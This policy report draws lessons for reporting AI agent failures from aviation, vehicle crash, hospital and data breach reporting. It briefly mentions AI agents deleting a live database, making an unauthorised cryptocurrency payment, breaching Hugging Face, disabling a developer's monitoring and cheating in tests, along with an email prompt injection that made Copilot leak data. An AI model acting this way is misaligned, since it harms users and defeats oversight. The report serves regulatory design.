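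The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, began inviting voluntary reports in 1975 and promised not to use them against the people who sent them. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, many people in aviation were still uneasy about giving sensitive information to the agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does not regulate airlines, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

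A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller sends NASA an account of an incident, with their name on a separate strip. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says that two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the sender with questions. NASA then returns the strip as proof of filing, removes anything that could identify the people involved and destroys the original. If the report describes a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. It also publishes selected reports in a searchable database.

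The returned strip can protect its owner from punishment. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency will not fine a person or suspend their licence for a violation if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
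- the person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA can still record the violation and act on evidence from other sources. NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. These numbers cannot show whether flying has become safer. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not verify the reports, and the FAA warns that many people never file one, so the data are generally unsuitable for measuring trends. For example, reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, but that doesn't mean each flight was safer.

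The system has also been hard to copy. Wei and Heim, who studied reporting in nine US industries, found that only 23 of about 800 railroad companies had joined a similar scheme, also run by NASA. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers might be equally reluctant because they compete closely and keep many technical details secret. The FAA runs some of its other reporting programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

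### Automated vehicles: a prompt report that left out the main fact

Since 2021, an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, has required named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Companies can't easily argue that they did not have to report. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a crash is any physical impact that allegedly causes damage or injury, and a company has notice of a crash as soon as it hears about it from any source. A customer's complaint or a news story is enough, even if the company has not verified it. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, a provider can work out whether its system probably caused the harm before it has to report.

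Until June 2025, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day and update their reports after ten. NHTSA then replaced both deadlines with a single five-day deadline (Mayer Brown, 2025). Companies now report less serious crashes monthly, and no longer have to report many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one. NHTSA estimates that the order now takes companies 19,208 hours a year. The changes included eliminating whole categories of work that accounted for 5,639 hours. Consumer Reports, a consumer advocacy group, complained in *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025) that the changes ended some useful reporting and did little about companies that under-report.

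Some under-reporting is unintentional. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that learns of them only when owners call. NHTSA also does not collect mileage or fleet sizes, so nobody can calculate a company's crash rate from these reports alone.

The best-known misleading report came from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, under the original one-day rule. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day and sent a second report within the ten-day deadline, but did not mention the dragging in either report.

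Cruise's staff also played officials a video of the crash. A law firm Cruise later hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing the dragging, and that the staff did not point it out. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging.

California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million, and a state utilities regulator fined it $112,500. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, probably trivial compared with the cost of losing the permits. The chief executive resigned within a month of the suspension. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though it blamed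 costs and competition.

The one-day deadline got Cruise to file its report quickly but didn't ensure that it was complete. Officials found the omission because they could compare the report with a video. To check an AI company's report in the same way, they would need the agent's logs.

### Hospitals: harm that staff did not think to report

The inspector general of the US health department measured how much patient harm hospital reporting systems miss. Reviewers examined the medical records of a random sample of patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Investigators then asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems had recorded each case of harm the reviewers found.

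*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that every hospital had a reporting system, but together the systems had captured only about 14% of the harm. In about six in ten of all cases, hospital administrators said that staff had not seen the event as something to report. In another quarter, they said that staff usually reported such events but had not done so this time. Fear of blame was not the main explanation they gave. The inspector general's 2025 follow-up, which used patients from October 2018, found that hospitals still missed about half of the harm, though the two studies may not be strictly comparable.

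An engineer who restores a deleted database may similarly regard the deletion as routine. A safe harbour or a larger fine would not help if the engineer does not realise that the event is reportable. The inspector general recommended giving hospitals a list of events to report. An AI regulator could publish a similar list for agents, including unauthorised payments and deletions outside the assigned task.

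Reporting can be much more complete when the event is easy to recognise and many people can report it. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. An AI regulator would probably learn of more failures if it took reports from vendors, customers and people outside the company as well as from developers.

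### Data breaches: a modest reduction in harm

Breach notification laws offer the best evidence on whether mandatory disclosure reduces harm. US states adopted these laws in different years, so Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti could compare identity theft in states with and without them. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), they used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

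The reduction could have come from people protecting themselves after a warning, or from companies improving their security to avoid having to send one. Complaints are also an imperfect measure, because many victims never complain. A notice may prompt some of them to do so, which would make the laws look less effective than they were.

A later study by Kesari (2023), which Wei and Heim describe, found that requiring companies to report breaches to the state attorney general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. It also found that in states that exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies did not report them even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A small exception in an AI reporting law, such as one for failures during testing, could have as large an effect.

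### What a useful agent report contains

Suppose the dental software company had to report the deletion and wrote: "On Friday evening an AI agent deleted a live database. We restored the data on Saturday and have changed the agent's permissions." This report is true, and it would answer all four questions on California's form if the company added a sentence on why the event was reportable and another on whether it involved internal use. But an engineer at another company could not use it to tell whether their own agent might do the same thing.

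Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups, each of which would call for a different remedy here:

- **System factors** come from how developers trained and built the agent. The vendor's code might have cut off the label that marked the database as live, in which case the vendor needs to fix the code.
- **Contextual factors** come from the task, the tools and the information available. The two databases might have had almost identical names, in which case the dental company should rename one and restrict the agent's account.
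- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in how the agent handled what it had. It might have received a clear label and deleted the database anyway, in which case the model's developer may need to change the model.

Public accounts of AI agent failures often don't explain the cause. In 2025, researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public notices that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the email's instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Without knowing this, outsiders cannot judge whether the fix was adequate.

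Ezell and colleagues recommend putting some information in every report and keeping the more sensitive records for investigators who ask.

| Subject | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Relevant log extracts, with personal data removed | Everything that went into and came out of the model and the agent's other components, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
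| System | The exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings and links to public documentation | Records of training, testing and safeguards, and of what changed in each version |
| Tools | Each tool's version, what it let the agent do and whether it required a login | What the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, how the agent got access and what state the tool was in before, during and after |

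The dental company could not fill in the whole table, because it knows the permissions and the state of the database but not how the developer trained the model. A regulator could ask each firm for the part it knows and combine the parts under one incident number.

Companies must keep logs long enough to still have them when somebody asks. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing complete logs for a default period, extending it when an incident needs investigation, and setting a longer period from the start for riskier work such as making purchases. The default period should be longer than failures usually take to discover. OpenAI, for example, took at least 67 days to discover its model's unauthorised cryptocurrency payment, and a log kept for 30 days would have been deleted by then.

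In September 2026, the research organisation GovAI published seven recommendations for improving the EU and US state rules. One is to specify the data that frontier developers must preserve. Another is to require more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions, which might have helped Hugging Face when it could not tell whose agents had attacked it.

Keeping more logs increases the risk to privacy. The dental company's logs may contain patients' names and appointments, which a thief could steal for as long as the company keeps them. One compromise would be to delete the patients' details after a month but keep the list of commands, accounts and times for a year. That list would usually be enough to establish what the agent did, though not always why. If a customer has arranged for the developer to store nothing, the customer would have to keep the log.

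### Near misses and the number of reports

GovAI's first recommendation is to extend mandatory reporting to near misses. The warning that could have saved TWA 514 came from a near miss. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

That ratio is also the main argument against requiring companies to report near misses. If it held for AI agents, a company with five harmful failures a year would have 1,500 near misses to report. At half an hour each, the reports would take 750 hours, which a 20-person software company could not spare. Most of them would also be trivial. NHTSA refused to add near misses to its crash order because of the extra burden on companies.

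A regulator could avoid most of this burden by requiring reports only of near misses that meet a simple factual test. The test might be whether an agent left its test environment, reached a stranger's system or had to be stopped just before an irreversible action on live data. Companies could report other near misses voluntarily, or as monthly totals. NHTSA's order already separates urgent reports from monthly ones. Its factual definition of a crash is also much harder to dispute than the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" in California's law.

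Lawmakers could also put most of the work on vendors. The coding agent's vendor can see sessions from many customers, so it is better placed to notice a recurring mistake. The dental company would only have to send the vendor a short notice and keep its log. This would fail if vendors ignored the notices, so deployers should also be able to report directly to the regulator.

A small company's burden depends on the number of forms as well as the number of incidents. According to Wei and Heim, 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 cyber incident reporting requirements, some of which overlap. By contrast, the US Coast Guard runs a single contact point for oil spills, railroad accidents and other emergencies, and forwards each report to the right agency. With a similar contact point for AI failures, the dental company would not have to work out which regulator to tell.

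### Failures during testing and internal use

GovAI also recommends covering incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Developers could reasonably object that they run tests to provoke failures. If they had to report every failed test, they might run fewer tests or make them easier.

An AI reporting rule could follow NHTSA's crash order, which covers prototype vehicles that are not yet on sale, but only when they crash on publicly accessible roads. For AI, the equivalent of a public road is any system that belongs to someone else. A developer would not have to report a model that cheats in a sealed test, but would have to report one that enters another company's computers, whether or not the model had been released. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face breach without any argument about deception or increased risk.

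A reporting rule limited to failures that affect outsiders would miss an agent that disabled only its developer's internal monitoring. The federal guidance on control incidents covers this kind of failure, and lawmakers could require reports of the most serious cases. These reports might contain trade secrets, so developers would have a stronger claim to keep them confidential than they would for reports of failures that harmed outsiders.

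### Safe harbours and negligence

A safe harbour limits the legal consequences of a failure for a firm that reports it promptly and in good faith. GovAI recommends piloting such arrangements, and there is some evidence that legal protection encourages reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. Physicians may not act as they said they would, and companies may respond differently because they have more lawyers.

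NASA's system protects individuals, while the FAA has a scheme for companies. The *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) lets a regulated company report its own apparent violations to the agency. Under an older version of the guidance, qualifying companies would receive a letter of correction instead of a civil penalty.

Careless companies could use a safe harbour to escape responsibility. In the dental example, a colleague had warned about the agent's permissions in March, and the team had put off the fix. If the company could avoid all consequences by filing a report after the deletion, it would have less reason to act on the next warning.

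In aviation, the protection is narrow. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes a pilot who lost it because his conduct was not inadvertent, even though it was not deliberate. By the same reasoning, a company that had ignored a specific warning might not qualify. But the law firm regards the ruling as a blow to the programme. Under a narrow safe harbour, firms that know they have been careless will expect to be refused protection, so they may not report the failures that regulators most need to hear about.

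A better compromise may be to bar plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but let them use the facts in it. A clinic suing the dental company could not use the engineer's candid report, but it could still obtain the agent's logs and the March warning and question the engineer. Victims would lose a convenient summary but keep their claims. This protection would help firms more than waiving a fine would, because in the cost model, California's $1 million penalty barely affects a large developer's decision, whereas lawsuits can make up much of the cost of disclosure.

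Kolt and colleagues would combine a liability safe harbour with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. A firm that filed a report like Cruise's would then lose its protection, which would make the safe harbour harder to abuse.

### Confidentiality and fines

NASA publishes incident narratives with the names removed. NHTSA publishes the company's name and the vehicle's make and model, but companies can ask it to withhold the narrative, the software version, and whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for. NASA's database would therefore teach an engineer more about preventing a similar failure, though a customer choosing between companies would prefer NHTSA's.

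Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems both encourage learning and hold companies responsible, because the two aims tend to require opposite designs. They suggest running separate systems. For AI agents, a regulator could receive mandatory reports of serious harm, while a body with no power to punish could collect reports of near misses.

Confidential reporting can leave victims uninformed. A regulator can address this by requiring companies to tell affected people directly, regardless of what it publishes. Removing company names from published reports would do little to disguise the few large developers, but it would work better for the thousands of companies that only use agents.

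Fines can encourage firms to report the failures they know of, but they also give firms more reason not to look for others. NHTSA's broad definition of notice makes it harder to ignore a complaint, but it doesn't make a company look for problems that nobody has complained about. Regulators could avoid rewarding ignorance by fining firms for inadequate logs or misleading reports and treating the original failure more leniently.

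Reporting duties should also be worded clearly, because companies exploit vague ones. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers that answered NHTSA's requests for information with confusing language and denied that problems were related to safety. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the same problems.

### Independent investigation

GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* goes further and proposes a dedicated agency to find their root causes. Both ideas resemble the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents but cannot regulate or fine anyone. Wei and Heim say that companies are more willing to take part because the board is independent and because they get access to information about the incident.

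An AI investigation board would need scarce experts and access to valuable secrets. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that regulators may lack the technical skill to analyse AI incidents in depth. They suggest that developers give investigators secure access, either at the developer's premises or through a specially built connection. METR and Redwood Research's review of the Hugging Face breach suggests that outsiders can do this work when a developer cooperates. When a developer refuses, investigators would need a law that requires it to cooperate.

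Small deployers could not afford such investigations and shouldn't have to pay for them. A board could choose a few cases each year based on what others might learn from them. The dental company's deletion would hardly justify an investigation on its own, but six similar deletions involving the same model might.

### Protecting employees who report

Whistleblowing is one of the few remedies for a deliberately incomplete report, because employees can reveal a failure that their managers have decided to hide. More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging, and any of them could have told a regulator. Wei and Heim leave whistleblowing out of their study, and none of GovAI's seven recommendations is about it.

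California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act, to the authorities or to a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across a failure while doing other work would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, and many agent failures are not illegal.

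The EU's whistleblower directive protects a wider range of workers. It covers reports of breaches of many EU laws, including the GDPR and, since August 2026, the AI Act. If the dental company were in Ireland and failed to tell its clinics about the deletion, an engineer could report that to the data protection authority. The directive would not clearly protect an engineer who reported a near miss that no law required the company to disclose.

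Employers worry that staff will misunderstand what they saw or reveal customers' data. Lawmakers can reduce both risks by protecting confidential reports to a regulator with enough staff to check them, and by requiring employees to have a reasonable belief rather than proof. Anonymity may reassure some employees, but Wei and Heim note that fear of reprisals persists even in anonymous systems, and that investigators can't easily ask the reporter for more details. NASA avoids much of this problem by letting analysts phone the reporter before it destroys the record of their name.

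### Passing the lesson to other firms

Finally, GovAI recommends that developers be required to plan how to fix a failure, that regulators check that they do so, and that other developers learn what went wrong. Reports achieve little without these steps. The inspector general followed up on 40 events that hospital staff had reported and found that the hospitals had investigated 28 and changed their policies or practices after only five.

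NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, but its alerts sometimes lead to changes. In 2023, it warned Los Angeles International Airport about confusing taxiway markings. The airport replied that the area met the official standards, but it agreed to enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge. The alert was useful because it identified a particular place and reached the people who could repaint the markings there.

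An equally useful alert about agents might tell every customer using a particular coding agent that one version confuses test and live databases with similar names, and advise them to use separate accounts. The leading developers' agreement to exchange warnings does not cover these customers, and the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the developers used the agreement.

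Developers may object that detailed warnings would help attackers and competitors. Wei and Heim accept that sharing security flaws is risky but consider sharing safety hazards essential to learning. A regulator could send the technical details of a security flaw only to firms that can fix it, then publish a summary after they do. A warning about an accidental deletion usually contains much less that needs to be kept secret. Advice to use separate accounts, for example, would be of little use to an attacker, and a customer could follow it the same day.
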